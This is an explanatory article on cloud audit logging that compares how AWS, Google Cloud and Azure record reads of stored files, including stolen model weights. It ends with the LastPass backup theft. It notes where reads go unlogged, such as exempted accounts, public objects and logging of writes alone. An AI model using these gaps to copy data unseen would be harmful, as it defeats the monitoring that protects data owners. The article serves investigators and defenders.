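# Cloud data-access logs that are off by default or cost extra

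## What a cloud audit log is, and why reading is recorded separately from managing

A cloud audit log is a cloud service's record of which identity did what in a customer's account, to which resource, when and from where. Companies use it after a break-in to find out what the intruder accessed or changed. The large services automatically record changes to a customer's systems, such as creating a storage area or granting a permission. They often do not record who read the stored data unless the customer turns that on, usually for a charge based on volume, or buys a more expensive licence. When reads are not recorded, an intruder who only copies files may leave no entry in the log.

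### Buckets, objects and requests

Much of the data in the cloud sits in object storage, which holds files and serves them over the network. A typical example is Amazon S3, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An object is a file plus metadata, such as the file's type and the date it was last changed. Objects sit in named containers, which AWS and Google call buckets. Microsoft's Azure calls them containers and calls the objects blobs. Each object has a key, which is its name within the bucket. According to AWS's *What is Amazon S3?*, the bucket name and key together give every object its own web address.

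A bucket can hold almost anything, including photographs, backups, customer records and the weights of an AI model. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

A program reads an object by sending a request, which S3 calls GetObject. It is an ordinary web request, documented in AWS's *GetObject*, that names the bucket and the key. If the requester has permission to read the object, S3 returns a success code, a few lines of description (length, date of last change) and then the contents. The requester can ask for a range of bytes instead of the whole file, but only one range per request, so fetching a very large file in a thousand pieces takes a thousand requests.

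S3 buckets are private by default, so permission depends on credentials. A program usually shows who it is acting for with an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. Temporary keys expire after a short time, while others work until somebody revokes them. S3 can't detect who is holding a key. AWS warns in *Secure access keys* that anyone who has the keys has the same level of access as their owner, so a thief with an engineer's key can get the file just as the engineer can. If the owner has made an object public, S3 provides it without requiring credentials.

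### Managing the bucket and reading what is in it

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit log as "a chronological record of system activities", including accesses as well as operations. AWS provides this log through a service called CloudTrail, which is active from the moment a customer opens an account. According to AWS, each entry records the identity that made a request, what was requested, when, and from which network address.

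Suppose a company wants to keep a model's weights in S3. An engineer creates a bucket, and CloudTrail writes an entry named CreateBucket with the engineer's identity and the time. When the engineer changes the bucket's permissions so that a colleague's program can read from it, CloudTrail writes another entry, PutBucketPolicy. Both are management events, which are actions that create, change or delete a resource or its settings. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* also calls them "control plane operations". The company can search the past 90 days of these entries for free. That period is the log's retention, or how long the service keeps entries before deleting them.

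On Tuesday the engineer uploads the file of weights, and on Wednesday the program downloads it. These are data-access events, actions on the stored data itself. (AWS calls them "data events" or "data plane operations".) By default, CloudTrail logs calls that concern the bucket but not requests made to the objects in it, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. So anyone who opens the log on Thursday finds Monday's two entries, which show who created the bucket and who was given the right to read from it, but not whether anyone uploaded or downloaded the file.

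The distinction is therefore between the container and its contents, so uploading or deleting a single file goes unrecorded, just as downloading one does. Google makes much the same distinction. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* classes creating a bucket and setting its permissions as Admin Activity, which Google always records, and fetching an object's data as Data Access, which Google records only for customers who enable it. Microsoft uses the same two terms as AWS. According to its *Azure control plane and data plane*, a customer creates a storage account through the control plane and reads the data in it through the data plane.

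Providers classify some borderline calls differently. Looking up a bucket's settings changes nothing, but AWS treats it as a bucket-level action and logs it by default, while Google classifies it as Data Access. An intruder who looked up a bucket's read permissions would leave an entry at AWS but, unless the customer had changed the default, none at Google.

Providers say they record reading separately from managing because of the volume of logs. A company creates a bucket once, but its programs may read the objects inside it thousands of times an hour. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says Data Access logs are off by default because they "can be quite large". AWS's *Logging data events* describes data events as often high in volume and warns of additional charges, though a customer can limit the cost by logging only chosen kinds of request.

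### Why a download leaves the bucket looking the same

Missing records of uploads and deletions are a nuisance, but those actions still leave visible traces. A deleted file is no longer there, an overwritten file has a new date, and S3 keeps the old copy if the customer has turned on versioning.

Downloading a file from S3 leaves the original unchanged, with the same name, size and date. Many older file systems record when somebody last opened a file, but S3 by default keeps only the date of the last change. AWS's *Unlocking efficient data lifecycle management for Amazon S3 with last access times* explains how this affects customers trying to cut storage bills, who can't tell from the bucket which files are no longer used. It proposes turning on a log of requests to the bucket and looking up the latest read of each file there. If the log shows no reads of a file, that means only that nobody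 has read it since logging began.

Azure offers a partial exception. According to a reply to KindCompute-6524 (2024), in *Tracking the Last Download Time of a Blob in Azure Storage*, a thread on Microsoft's question forum, customers can enable a "last access time" for each blob. It doesn't show who read the blob, and only the first read in 24 hours updates it. If the company's own program reads the weights at 9 a.m. and a thief reads them at noon, the time stays at 9 a.m.

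In practice, evidence that somebody read a file has to come from outside the bucket. The most direct evidence is a read record, the audit-log entry that the service produces when someone reads a stored file or message.

### Four conditions a read record can be in

Some services produce read records automatically and at no extra charge, but clear examples are scarce. The closest in Google's cloud is BigQuery, a database service for analysing large amounts of data. Its Data Access logs are the only ones that Google switches on for everybody, but they may not be free. The table of log types in Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* has a column that marks Data Access logs as chargeable, with no exception for BigQuery.

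More often the record is off by default. The service can produce it but doesn't until the customer changes a setting, usually for a charge based on volume. This is true of the download from the S3 bucket in the example above, and of reads in Azure's storage. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure doesn't collect or store the relevant logs until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" that sends them somewhere.

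Other vendors sell the record in a premium tier, a more expensive licence that customers need before the service will produce the record or let them see it. Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, has a log that lists the user, the time and the data read for each query, according to its *Access History*. Snowflake's *Account Usage* says the log is available only in the Enterprise Edition or higher and is kept for a year. Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records, gives customers on its larger editions seven kinds of event log free and keeps them for one day, but the wider set requires a paid add-on, according to its *An Architect’s Guide to Event Monitoring*. Microsoft was selling its record of mail reading in a premium tier when the Storm-0558 intruders got into government mailboxes in 2023.

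Finally, audit logs do not record some reads, whatever the customer sets or pays. Google's audit logs do not track access to public objects, which anyone can fetch without logging in. Google cites the privacy of the people fetching them as a reason. It directs customers who need such records to a separate usage log, which they also need to have set up beforehand.

These differences matter most when a company discovers an intrusion, because it can't go back and log earlier events. According to AWS's *How can I audit deleted or missing objects from my Amazon S3*, customers receive logs only for events that occurred after they turned logging on. If an intruder copied the weights on Wednesday and the company enables read records on Friday, the records will start on Friday. Neither payment nor a support request can recover records of Wednesday's reads, because CloudTrail never wrote them.

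Upgrading to a premium tier after the fact might reveal past records if the vendor had been producing them all along and only hiding them from customers on cheaper licences. It will not if the licence controlled whether the service produced the records at all. Customers usually cannot determine which is the case from a price list.

In *WKLD.07*, AWS notes that management events do not capture reads or writes of individual objects, and recommends logging data events for every bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data. To follow this advice, customers must know in advance which buckets those are.

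### Recorded, examined, noticed

Logging is the first of three steps in detecting an intrusion. The service has to produce a record, someone has to examine it, and someone has to notice the intrusion. Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds.

Say the company did turn on read records before Wednesday. CloudTrail delivers data events about every five minutes, according to AWS's *How do I see who accessed my Amazon S3 buckets and objects?*, so a record of the theft exists almost at once. But the company's staff won't find it on the Event history page, where they are used to looking, because that page never displays data events, even for customers who pay for them. They have to query the log files instead. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event* exists because the absence puzzles people who have just enabled the feature. Google has a similar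 problem. An employee with the ordinary "Logs Viewer" role can see Admin Activity entries but not the Data Access entries in their standard location, which require a second role, "Private Logs Viewer". In either cloud, a conscientious person could open the log, find no reads and wrongly conclude that there had been none.

Software can examine the logs using detection rules, which are tests that run over log entries and raise an alert when a pattern appears, such as a download from a country where the company has no staff. AWS customers can set up alarms that send an email when a chosen kind of activity occurs. Someone at the company still has to decide which activity should trigger an alarm, set it up, and read the emails.

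Noticing a theft is harder still, because a theft with stolen credentials produces an ordinary log entry. It names the engineer whose key the thief used and a file that the engineer may well read every day. Only the network address, the hour or the amount of data might look odd, and only to someone who knows what is normal for that file. AWS recommends giving each application its own key, partly because the log then has distinct entries for each, which makes it easier to tell which application did what.

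A company can also learn of an intrusion without any record of reads. The thief may demand a ransom, or the weights may turn up on a public website. The company then knows the weights were stolen, but it has no log entry showing when they were taken or whose key was used.

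## Which reads of stored files the large clouds record by default

As of 2026, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure do not record who reads the files in a customer's object storage until the customer turns on a setting. Under the default settings, someone with a stolen but valid credential can list a bucket and download everything in it, and the file names will not appear in any log. The clouds differ in how customers turn the records on, which reads stay unrecorded even then, and what other traces of those reads a customer has.

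### AWS: choosing data events

A customer who wants records of reads in S3 needs a trail, a CloudTrail setting that continuously delivers log files to a bucket. The customer also has to turn on data events, the category that includes these reads. By default, AWS leaves data events out of both trails and event data stores, its searchable alternative to log files. A company can therefore store years of CloudTrail files that contain no record of downloads. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* reminds customers to check that data events are turned on.

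The customer then chooses which data events to log, at an extra charge. One template in the AWS console logs every request to every object. Customers can also limit logging to particular buckets or calls, or to only reads or only writes. A trail limited to writes produces fewer entries and still records uploads and deletions, but it won't record a theft by download.

AWS customers select each type of resource for which they want data events logged. Dozens of types have data events, including database tables, message queues and the blocks of a disk snapshot (a saved copy of a server's disk). Customers who have selected only S3 objects will have no record of someone reading a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, or copying a snapshot block by block.

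Some companies let another firm, such as a contractor, read from their buckets using its own AWS account. AWS says CloudTrail delivers the log entry for each of these reads to both the requesting account and the bucket's owner, provided they have set up logging. The owner can then see what the contractor's account downloaded, even if someone used a key stolen from the contractor.

### Google Cloud: three types of Data Access log

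Google divides its Data Access logs into three types, which customers turn on separately. For Cloud Storage, its object storage service, Google Cloud defines them roughly as follows:

- **ADMIN_READ** covers reading settings, such as looking up who has permission to use a bucket, and listing the buckets in a project.
- **DATA_READ** covers downloading an object and listing the objects in a bucket.
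- **DATA_WRITE** covers creating, changing and deleting objects.

Google Cloud's Data Access audit logs are off by default for every service except some in BigQuery, according to *Enable Data Access audit logs*. A customer can turn them on for one service or all services, and for a single project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. Lower levels inherit the setting and can add to it but not reduce it, so if a security team turns on DATA_READ for the organisation, an engineer who runs one project can't turn it off there.

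The engineer may still be able to avoid the logs, because Google lets customers exempt chosen users and programs from them. Google gives internal testing accounts as an example. Anyone with permission to edit a project's access policy can add names to its exemption list, though they can't remove names that the organisation has exempted. Someone who stole an exempted account's credential would leave no Data Access entries for the exempted types, even if the customer had turned on all three types. Adding an exemption changes the access policy, and Google always records such changes as Admin Activity.

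As described earlier, Google's audit logs leave out reads of objects that anyone can fetch without logging in. They also leave out reads of resources shared with everyone who signs in with a Google account. If an engineer shares a bucket with that group by mistake, the Admin Activity log will show the permission change, but no audit log will show who downloaded the files afterwards, whatever logging the customer has turned on.

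With read logging on, CloudTrail records requests by anonymous users, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, and Microsoft says Azure logs successful anonymous requests too. These entries show that someone fetched a public file, but not who.

BigQuery is the exception mentioned earlier. Customers can't disable its Data Access logs, although they still have to turn on logging for a few parts of the service, such as the interface for reserving computing capacity. If a company keeps the same customer list in BigQuery and Cloud Storage, Google records an employee's query of the BigQuery table but by default doesn't record a download of the file from Cloud Storage.

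### Azure: a diagnostic setting and a destination

Azure automatically records management events in an activity log. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure keeps entries for 90 days without charge, whatever the volume, and customers can't change or delete them. The activity log does not usually include reads, which belong to a separate set called resource logs.

To keep resource logs, the customer creates a diagnostic setting for the storage account, choosing what to log and where to send it. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists three categories for blobs: StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete. Downloads are in StorageRead, so a customer who selects only the other two will have logging turned on but no record of downloads.

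The logs can go to a Log Analytics workspace, where staff can search the entries, to another storage account, or as a stream to some other system. They can't go to the storage account they describe, because writing each entry there would produce another entry. Microsoft charges for exporting all three categories.

Azure customers have to create a diagnostic setting for each storage account, so a new account may have none. Companies can use Azure Policy, a tool for applying rules across many resources, to create the settings. At Google, a new project inherits whatever logging the organisation has turned on.

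Even with StorageRead on, the record may be incomplete, because Microsoft logs requests to blob storage on a "best-effort basis". Microsoft uses the same phrase for an older logging system, Storage Analytics, where it means that most requests produce an entry but Microsoft doesn't guarantee that the logs are complete or on time. Storage Analytics is also off by default, and Microsoft now recommends the newer logs instead.

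By default, Azure counts the requests to each storage account and the bytes sent out, minute by minute. Customers can split these totals by type of operation and kind of credential, but the totals don't identify the files read or who read them.

### The same theft on three clouds

Suppose a company keeps 100 files in one bucket, and a thief steals the credential of an employee who has permission to read them. The thief lists the bucket with one request, then downloads the files with one request each. The table shows what the company's audit logs contain under the default settings and what they contain if the company turned on read logging before the theft.

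| Cloud | What the thief does | Default settings | Read logging on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Lists the bucket | Probably no entry | One entry |
| AWS | Downloads 100 files | No entries | 100 GetObject entries |
| Google Cloud | Lists the bucket | No entry | One DATA_READ entry |
| Google Cloud | Downloads 100 files | No entries | 100 DATA_READ entries |
| Azure | Lists the bucket | No entry | One ListBlobs entry, on a best-effort basis |
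| Azure | Downloads 100 files | No entries | 100 GetBlob entries, on a best-effort basis |

AWS's rule is clearer for downloads than for listings. GetObject, the call that downloads a file, is AWS's standard example of a data event, so CloudTrail omits it by default. Listing a bucket's contents is a request to the bucket, and CloudTrail does log bucket-level calls by default. But AWS's examples of those calls, such as CreateBucket and PutBucketPolicy, create or configure a bucket, so a listing most likely counts as a data event. If CloudTrail did log it, the company would know that someone had looked at the file names, but not whether anyone had taken the files.

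Google's list of operations puts both "Listing objects" and "Getting object data" under DATA_READ. Microsoft's *Storage Analytics logged operations and status messages* lists both ListBlobs and GetBlob for Azure.

Under the default settings, the logs on all three clouds contain nothing about the 100 downloads. They can show that the company created the bucket and gave the employee permission to read it, if those events are recent enough. An Azure customer could still check the automatic totals, which would show 100 more GetBlob requests than usual and a rise in outgoing data. If the company's own programs read thousands of files an hour, nobody would notice 100 more, but the rise might stand out on a quiet account or if the files were very large. Microsoft suggests an alert for when outgoing data exceeds 500 GiB in a day, but the customer has to set it up, and the theft of 100 ordinary documents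 would fall far below that threshold.

With read logging on, all three clouds record which files a thief read and when. How well the entries identify the thief depends on the credential used. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage*, for instance, says that an entry for a request made with a shared account key can't be traced to an individual.

The number of entries may not match the number of files. If the thief's program fetches large files in pieces, the 100 files could produce thousands of GetObject entries.

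The thief might copy the files to another bucket instead of downloading them. Google treats each copy as both a read and a write and logs them as two separate entries, so a company with only DATA_WRITE turned on would have some record of the copying but none of a plain download.

### S3's server access logs

S3 can also keep a server access log, which is separate from CloudTrail. Customers turn it on for each bucket, and it records requests to that bucket, including downloads. It is the cheaper way to record reads, since AWS delivers the log files to another bucket without charge and bills only for storing them.

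AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Most requests produce a record, usually within a few hours, but a record may arrive much later, arrive twice or never arrive. AWS says losses and duplicates are rare. For about an hour after a company turns on logging, S3 may log some requests and miss others, so if the company suspects an intruder is active, the log may lack some of the intruder's requests from that hour.

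In the example, a company with server access logs would probably find records of most or all of the 100 downloads some hours after the theft. If it found 97, it couldn't conclude that the thief hadn't downloaded the other three files. AWS notes that its billing usage reports may include requests that are missing from the server access log. By comparing the two, the company could learn that records were missing, but not which files they concerned.

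CloudTrail has several advantages as evidence. It delivers data events in minutes, and its log files, unlike server access logs, have digital signatures that customers can use to check for alterations. It can also deliver logs to a bucket in a different AWS account. Server access logs delivered free to a bucket have to stay in the same account as the data, where an intruder with broad enough permissions could delete them.

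Server access logs record requests made with invalid credentials, which CloudTrail omits, although CloudTrail does record requests from valid users who lack permission. If the thief first tried keys that the company had revoked, those failed attempts would appear only in the server access log. AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging requests to buckets and objects, and for audit trails used in compliance or security analysis, but customers can run both kinds of logging.

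### S3 Express One Zone, which gained read records in July 2024

CloudTrail could not record reads of objects in S3 Express One Zone until July 2024. This faster version of S3 keeps a customer's data in a single zone, close to the machines that use it, and stores objects in what AWS calls directory buckets. Before then, CloudTrail could log the creation and deletion of these buckets, but not uploads or downloads of the objects in them.

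On 9 July 2024, AWS announced object-level logging for S3 Express One Zone in every region that offers the storage (*Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events*, 2024). A customer investigating an earlier theft from this storage would find no CloudTrail record of the reads, no matter how they had set up logging.

Data events for S3 directory buckets are also off by default, and customers can easily leave them out by mistake. AWS offers basic and advanced ways of choosing data events, and only the advanced one covers directory buckets. A customer who ticks "Select all S3 buckets in your account" in the basic one will get records for ordinary buckets but not for directory buckets.

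AWS does not offer S3 Express One Zone in its Beijing and Ningxia regions, according to its *Amazon Simple Storage Service in Amazon Web Services China*. The 19 regions listed in AWS's *S3 Express One Zone Availability Zones and Regions* include Hong Kong but none in mainland China. A page in AWS's separate documentation for Beijing and Ningxia states that CloudTrail does not support object-level logging for this storage, but the limit has no practical effect there because customers can't buy the storage.

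Another page of the Chinese documentation, AWS's *Logging with Amazon CloudTrail for directory buckets*, describes the same optional logging as elsewhere. The conflicting statement is probably out of date, and it doesn't show that customers in any region had the storage but lacked the logging after July 2024.

### Why the default is off, and who advises changing it

Google says it leaves data-access logs off by default because of their volume, while AWS and Microsoft mention volume mainly to warn customers who are about to turn logging on. AWS cautions that a busy bucket can quickly generate thousands of log entries and tells customers to be mindful of how long they leave data events on. Microsoft warns that Log Analytics may be expensive for an account with very many requests, and suggests that customers who rarely need the logs send them to ordinary storage and query them there.

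Read volume explains the default better for some buckets than for others. A bucket of images for a popular website may get millions of reads a day, and few customers would want a log entry for each. A bucket of contracts that three people open once a month would produce hardly any entries, yet all three clouds apply the same default to both buckets and leave customers to distinguish between them.

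Google records data access in BigQuery by default, so it doesn't consider log volume an obstacle everywhere. Its overview of audit logs doesn't explain this exception. One possible reason is that a single query can read a very large table, while a program that reads the same data as separate files has to make a request for each one, which would create many more log entries.

Most of the advice to customers is to turn read logging on, with some reservations. Google recommends enabling Data Access logs "when possible", though the reason it gives is that they help its support staff troubleshoot problems. AWS recommends logging data events for every bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. This can conflict with its caution about how long to log a busy bucket, since a sensitive bucket can also be busy and nobody knows in advance when someone will try to steal data from it.

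The best-known advice from outside the providers comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes checklists of secure settings, called benchmarks. Version 3.0.0 of its Azure benchmark includes an item on logging read, write and delete requests for blobs. Tenable, whose software checks systems against such lists, gives the steps for each storage account in *4.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*. The item belongs to Level 2, the stricter of the benchmark's two levels, and comes with a warning that logging can greatly increase storage costs and that customers shouldn't enable it before working out whether they need it. A company can therefore meet Level 1 without recording who downloads its blobs.

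The equivalent advice for Google Cloud has fewer reservations. Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity*, from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends tracking all read and write access to user data. Cloudaware, which sells cloud management software, has a similar rule that treats DATA_READ as no less important than DATA_WRITE. It also requires customers to exempt no users from the logs, so a thief could not avoid being logged by stealing an exempt account's credentials.

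## What a read record proves, and what is left without one

A read record can show which credential was used to fetch a file and when, and often how much of the file the service sent. It can't show who used the credential or what they did with the copy. A customer without read records may still have bills, traffic totals or a security alert, but none of these gives a full list of the files an intruder took.

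### The fields of one entry

AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* includes a sample S3 server access log entry, dated 29 April 2026, that records the download of a quarterly report. CloudWatch Logs is a paid AWS service for storing and searching logs, and customers can have the access log delivered there instead of to a bucket. The table matches the entry's main fields to the questions an investigator would ask.

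| Question | What the sample entry contains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the file? | A role named DataAnalystRole, with its account number | Which person or program was using the role |
| How did they prove their identity? | A signature in the request's header | Which access key made the signature |
| Where did the request come from? | The address 203.0.113.45, in the AWS region us-east-1 | Whether another machine passed the request on |
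| What program sent it? | AWS's toolkit for Java, version 2.20.0 | Whether the program gave its real name |
| Which file? | reports/2026/quarterly-summary.parquet | What the file contains |
| When? | 14:32:16 UTC | |
| How much? | 1,048,576 bytes sent, from a file of 1,048,576 bytes | Whether the requester kept the copy |

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that people and programs can take on temporarily. If ten analysts can use DataAnalystRole, a log entry naming that role narrows the search to those ten and anyone who has stolen access from one of them.

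CloudTrail gives more detail about identity. A sample CloudTrail entry that AWS publishes for S3 Tables, a related service, includes the access key's ID, so if an engineer has two keys, the company can see which one to revoke. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, CloudTrail also records whether the user signed in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

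CloudTrail is less dependable for showing how much data was taken. AWS says CloudTrail does not capture bytes transferred, though the figure may be available for some operations, including GetObject. An investigator who needs to know both which key a thief used and how much data they took might want both of AWS's logs.

Azure's log entries can include the requester's user name. They also contain a hash of the key or token, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the original. A request made with a shared account key can't be traced to an individual, but the hash lets an investigator find every other logged request made with the same key.

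When a signed-in user downloads a file through a web browser outside Google's management console, Google Cloud removes the user's email address and network address from the Data Access entry. The customer can see that someone downloaded the file, but needs a separate usage log to find out more.

Signed URLs cause a similar problem. A signed URL is a link that lets anyone who has it fetch a file until the link expires. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report* lists leaked signed URLs as a threat to stored data. S3's access log marks requests made through signed URLs, so an investigator can tell that someone used one, but not who had it.

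AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* calls the network address "apparent" because proxies and firewalls can hide the machine that made the request. In the sample, the region field shows that the request came from inside AWS, in the us-east-1 region. The field is empty for requests from ordinary internet addresses and for some private connections to AWS, so an empty field doesn't prove that the file left the cloud.

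The name of the program can include details such as the versions of AWS's command-line tool, the Python language and Linux, as in one example in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. If a company's own software always uses the Java toolkit, a read by the command-line tool would stand out. But the requesting program supplies this text itself, so a familiar name is weak evidence that the request was legitimate.

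Customers can add some context to the log. Google lets a program attach up to four labels to a request, such as a job number or a reason for opening the file, and copies them into the log. S3 likewise logs extra text that a program adds to the request's web address. A company whose programs always attach a job number could search the log for reads that lack one.

The sample request took 45 milliseconds in total, and S3 sent the whole file. The log doesn't record what happened next. The requester may have deleted the file straight away, stored it, or passed it to someone else.

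### Looking at a file's details, or taking the file

An intruder may request a file's metadata without downloading its contents. An investigator needs to tell the two apart, because a thousand downloads could be a serious theft, while the same number of metadata requests might reveal little.

Veronica Marinov, who investigates intrusions for the cloud security company Mitiga, tested Google Cloud Storage's logs with read logging turned on (Marinov, 2023, in *Security Advisory*). Marinov accessed files in five ways, including reading them, downloading them, copying them to an outside server and viewing only their metadata, and the log recorded each as "Object Get". Marinov concluded that a company might be unable to work out what an intruder had stolen, or whether the intruder had stolen anything.

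The advisory says AWS does better because it gives each kind of access its own event name, but the captions in its appendix give only copying a separate name, CopyObject. They put viewing metadata, downloading and reading under GetObject. S3 also has a separate call for fetching only metadata, HeadObject, which CloudTrail can log under its own name, so the event name may depend on which call a program makes. AWS suggests leaving HeadObject events out of the log to save money. The byte count, where there is one, also helps distinguish metadata requests from reads, since a metadata request returns none of the file's contents.

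No storage log could fully distinguish reading from downloading, because in both cases the service sends the contents and the receiving program either displays or saves them. The service performs different operations for metadata requests and copies, so a log can distinguish those.

Google told Marinov that it didn't consider the finding a vulnerability, but it accepted that its logging could be better for investigating this kind of theft. Its current documentation still puts fetching an object's data and fetching its metadata in the same category, DATA_READ, though individual entries may differ in other fields. Google has since made a clearer change to how it logs copies.

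### A copy made inside the same cloud

A thief can copy files to another bucket instead of downloading them. That bucket may be in an account the thief controls.

In Marinov's test, a copy to another organisation's bucket looked like any other read in the log. Google's documentation now describes an additional field in the read's log entry, which gives the destination bucket when a program copies an object with Google's "rewrite" operation. The documentation doesn't give the date Google added the field, so a company investigating an old theft can't assume that its entries will include it. In recent entries, an investigator can compare the destination with a list of the company's own buckets. An unfamiliar name would be strong evidence of theft, and much easier to spot than one more read among thousands.

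S3's server access log also distinguishes copies from ordinary downloads. AWS writes two records for each copy, one for the read and one for the write. The read record has its own operation name and identifies the original bucket and file, but its listed fields don't include the destination. The write record concerns the destination bucket, so it would presumably go to that bucket's owner, if they had logging on. The victim would know that someone had copied the file within AWS, but might need CloudTrail or AWS's help to find out where it went.

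### A file fetched in pieces

Suppose a thief downloads a 100 GB file of model weights in 1,000 pieces of 100 MB. S3's access log should contain about 1,000 entries, each showing 100 MB sent from a 100 GB object. The total matches the size of the file, which suggests that the thief has all of it.

The log format has no field for which part of a file the program requested, so 1,000 requests for the first piece would produce the same totals as 1,000 requests that covered the whole file. The entries alone therefore don't quite prove that the program read the whole file, though an investigator would probably assume it did.

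Azure's log can show whether a thief who downloaded a file in pieces got all of it. Its downloadRange field gives the first and last byte of each partial request, so an investigator can line up the pieces and check for gaps. But Microsoft delivers these entries on a best-effort basis, so a gap could mean either that the thief didn't download that piece or that Azure failed to log the request.

### A valid credential in the wrong hands

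The hardest case is the stolen credential described earlier, because the entry looks legitimate and every field in it can be accurate.

Investigators then have to compare the entry with normal activity. AWS publishes searches for this, one that totals the gigabytes each user downloaded on a given day and another that lists network addresses that made more than 100 requests. Marinov recommends that Google's customers look for unusual times, identities and addresses, and for bursts of reads by a single identity.

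These comparisons require past read records. A company that turned on read logging last week doesn't know what a normal month looks like, and it has no entries for an employee who reads the files once a quarter. Intruders can sometimes keep their activity out of a log or make the entries misleading, so finding nothing suspicious doesn't prove that nobody took anything.

Marinov's other recommendations aim to prevent the theft, such as setting a boundary around Google's services that data can't cross without permission and removing read permissions people don't need. A company that has done this can infer more from each log entry, because fewer people had a legitimate reason to make the request.

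### Bills, traffic totals and network logs

A company that had no read logging during a theft has to look for indirect evidence. The table compares the main kinds of indirect evidence with a read record.

| Evidence | Identity | File | Amount of data | What the customer can search afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read record | The credential | Yes | Often | Individual reads since logging began |
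| Bill or usage report | No | No | Totals | Past totals |
| Request metrics | At most, the kind of credential | No | Totals | Past totals |
| Network flow log | Network addresses | No | Per connection | Connections since logging began |
| Provider's internal records | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Nothing directly |
| Threat-detection alert | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Past alerts |

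Bills are the evidence a company is most likely to have already. Providers generally charge for data that leaves their cloud, so a very large download may appear as a higher charge. But a bill won't show that a thief read one contract or one customer list.

Metrics are more precise about time. S3 customers have to turn on request metrics, but Azure customers already have the automatic totals described earlier. Azure splits these totals by kind of credential, so if all of a company's programs sign in with user accounts, a sudden 50 GB sent in response to shared-key requests would need an explanation. According to Microsoft, the figure for outgoing data also includes traffic that stays inside Azure, so a large copy to another Azure account should raise the total even if it doesn't raise the bill.

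Network flow logs list connections to and from machines on a customer's own network, with addresses and byte counts. They can help if an intruder pulled the files through one of the customer's servers, but they show a connection to the storage service without naming the files. An intruder with a stolen key can also contact the storage service directly from elsewhere, and that traffic never crosses the customer's network.

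Providers may also have internal records that customers can't see. A customer can ask for help, but can't know in advance what the provider has kept or will share.

### Alerts from reads the customer never logged

AWS and Microsoft both sell services that check reads of stored files for signs of theft, and neither service requires the customer to turn on read logging.

Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, has an optional feature called S3 Protection. It analyses CloudTrail data events from all of a customer's buckets in a region, including downloads, uploads, deletions and requests to list a bucket, according to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*. Because listing a bucket is a data event, CloudTrail's default settings don't record it. If GuardDuty detects suspicious activity, it produces an alert, which AWS calls a finding.

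Before July 2020, customers had to turn on CloudTrail data events to get this kind of monitoring. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty expands threat detection coverage* (2020) announced that GuardDuty would connect to S3 directly and process only security-relevant events, which would lower the cost. New GuardDuty customers get S3 Protection automatically, free for 30 days, after which AWS charges for it unless they switch it off. Customers who already had GuardDuty in 2020 had to add the feature themselves.

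Microsoft Defender for Storage works similarly. Microsoft says the service continuously analyses activity data from Azure's storage services without needing diagnostic logs. It says the service might raise an alert when someone uses an access token from an unusual place, or when a series of reads looks like automated copying.

AWS and Microsoft can therefore examine reads for customers who have no read records of their own, but they may not record every read for every customer. GuardDuty starts analysing data events when the customer enables S3 Protection, and AWS doesn't say that it stores them before then.

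The customer receives alerts but not the underlying events. Suppose Defender alerts a company on Friday to strange reads from a storage account. The company will want to know what else the same credential read that week, but it will have no log to check if it never turned on StorageRead logging.

Alerts also depend on what the service classifies as suspicious. Microsoft reports that the most common storage alert, for an unusual application accessing an account, occurs about 1,300 times a month on average across industries. The application could be a thief's tool or a new program an employee installed, and read records are one of the best ways to find out which. A thief who behaves like an employee may not trigger an alert.

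GuardDuty also ignores requests made without credentials because it treats the files as public. If a company exposes a bucket by mistake, S3 Protection won't produce a finding when strangers download its files.

### The theft of LastPass's backups

In 2022, an intruder copied a backup database from S3 buckets belonging to LastPass, a password manager company. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283 for letting senior staff open their work password vaults on personal devices and link them to personal accounts. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) details what LastPass found out and when.

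The first warning concerned a related break-in. On 11 August 2022, GuardDuty flagged an employee's account for trying to use permissions it didn't have. LastPass found that an intruder had taken over a software developer's laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 source code repositories. One of the repositories held an encrypted copy of a key needed to read the backups.

An intruder then broke into a senior engineer's home computer and got into the engineer's work vault, which contained the other keys. AWS logs show that someone used the stolen keys to copy the backup database between 19 August and 22 September, and the ICO mentions no alert during those nearly five weeks. On 15 September, LastPass's chief executive said there was no evidence that the incident involved any access to customer data. The statement was about the first break-in, but by then the intruder had been copying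 customer data for almost four weeks.

GuardDuty was also the first to flag the second break-in. It raised alerts on 15 and 22 October, after the intruder tried actions that were unusual for the stolen identity. The first alert came 57 days after the copying began and 23 days after it ended. LastPass's security operations centre couldn't confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it emailed a list of people responsible for the company's AWS systems. All but one of them worked for GoTo, the business from which LastPass was separating, and nobody was sure who should investigate. The LastPass security operations team didn't learn of the alerts until 2 November.

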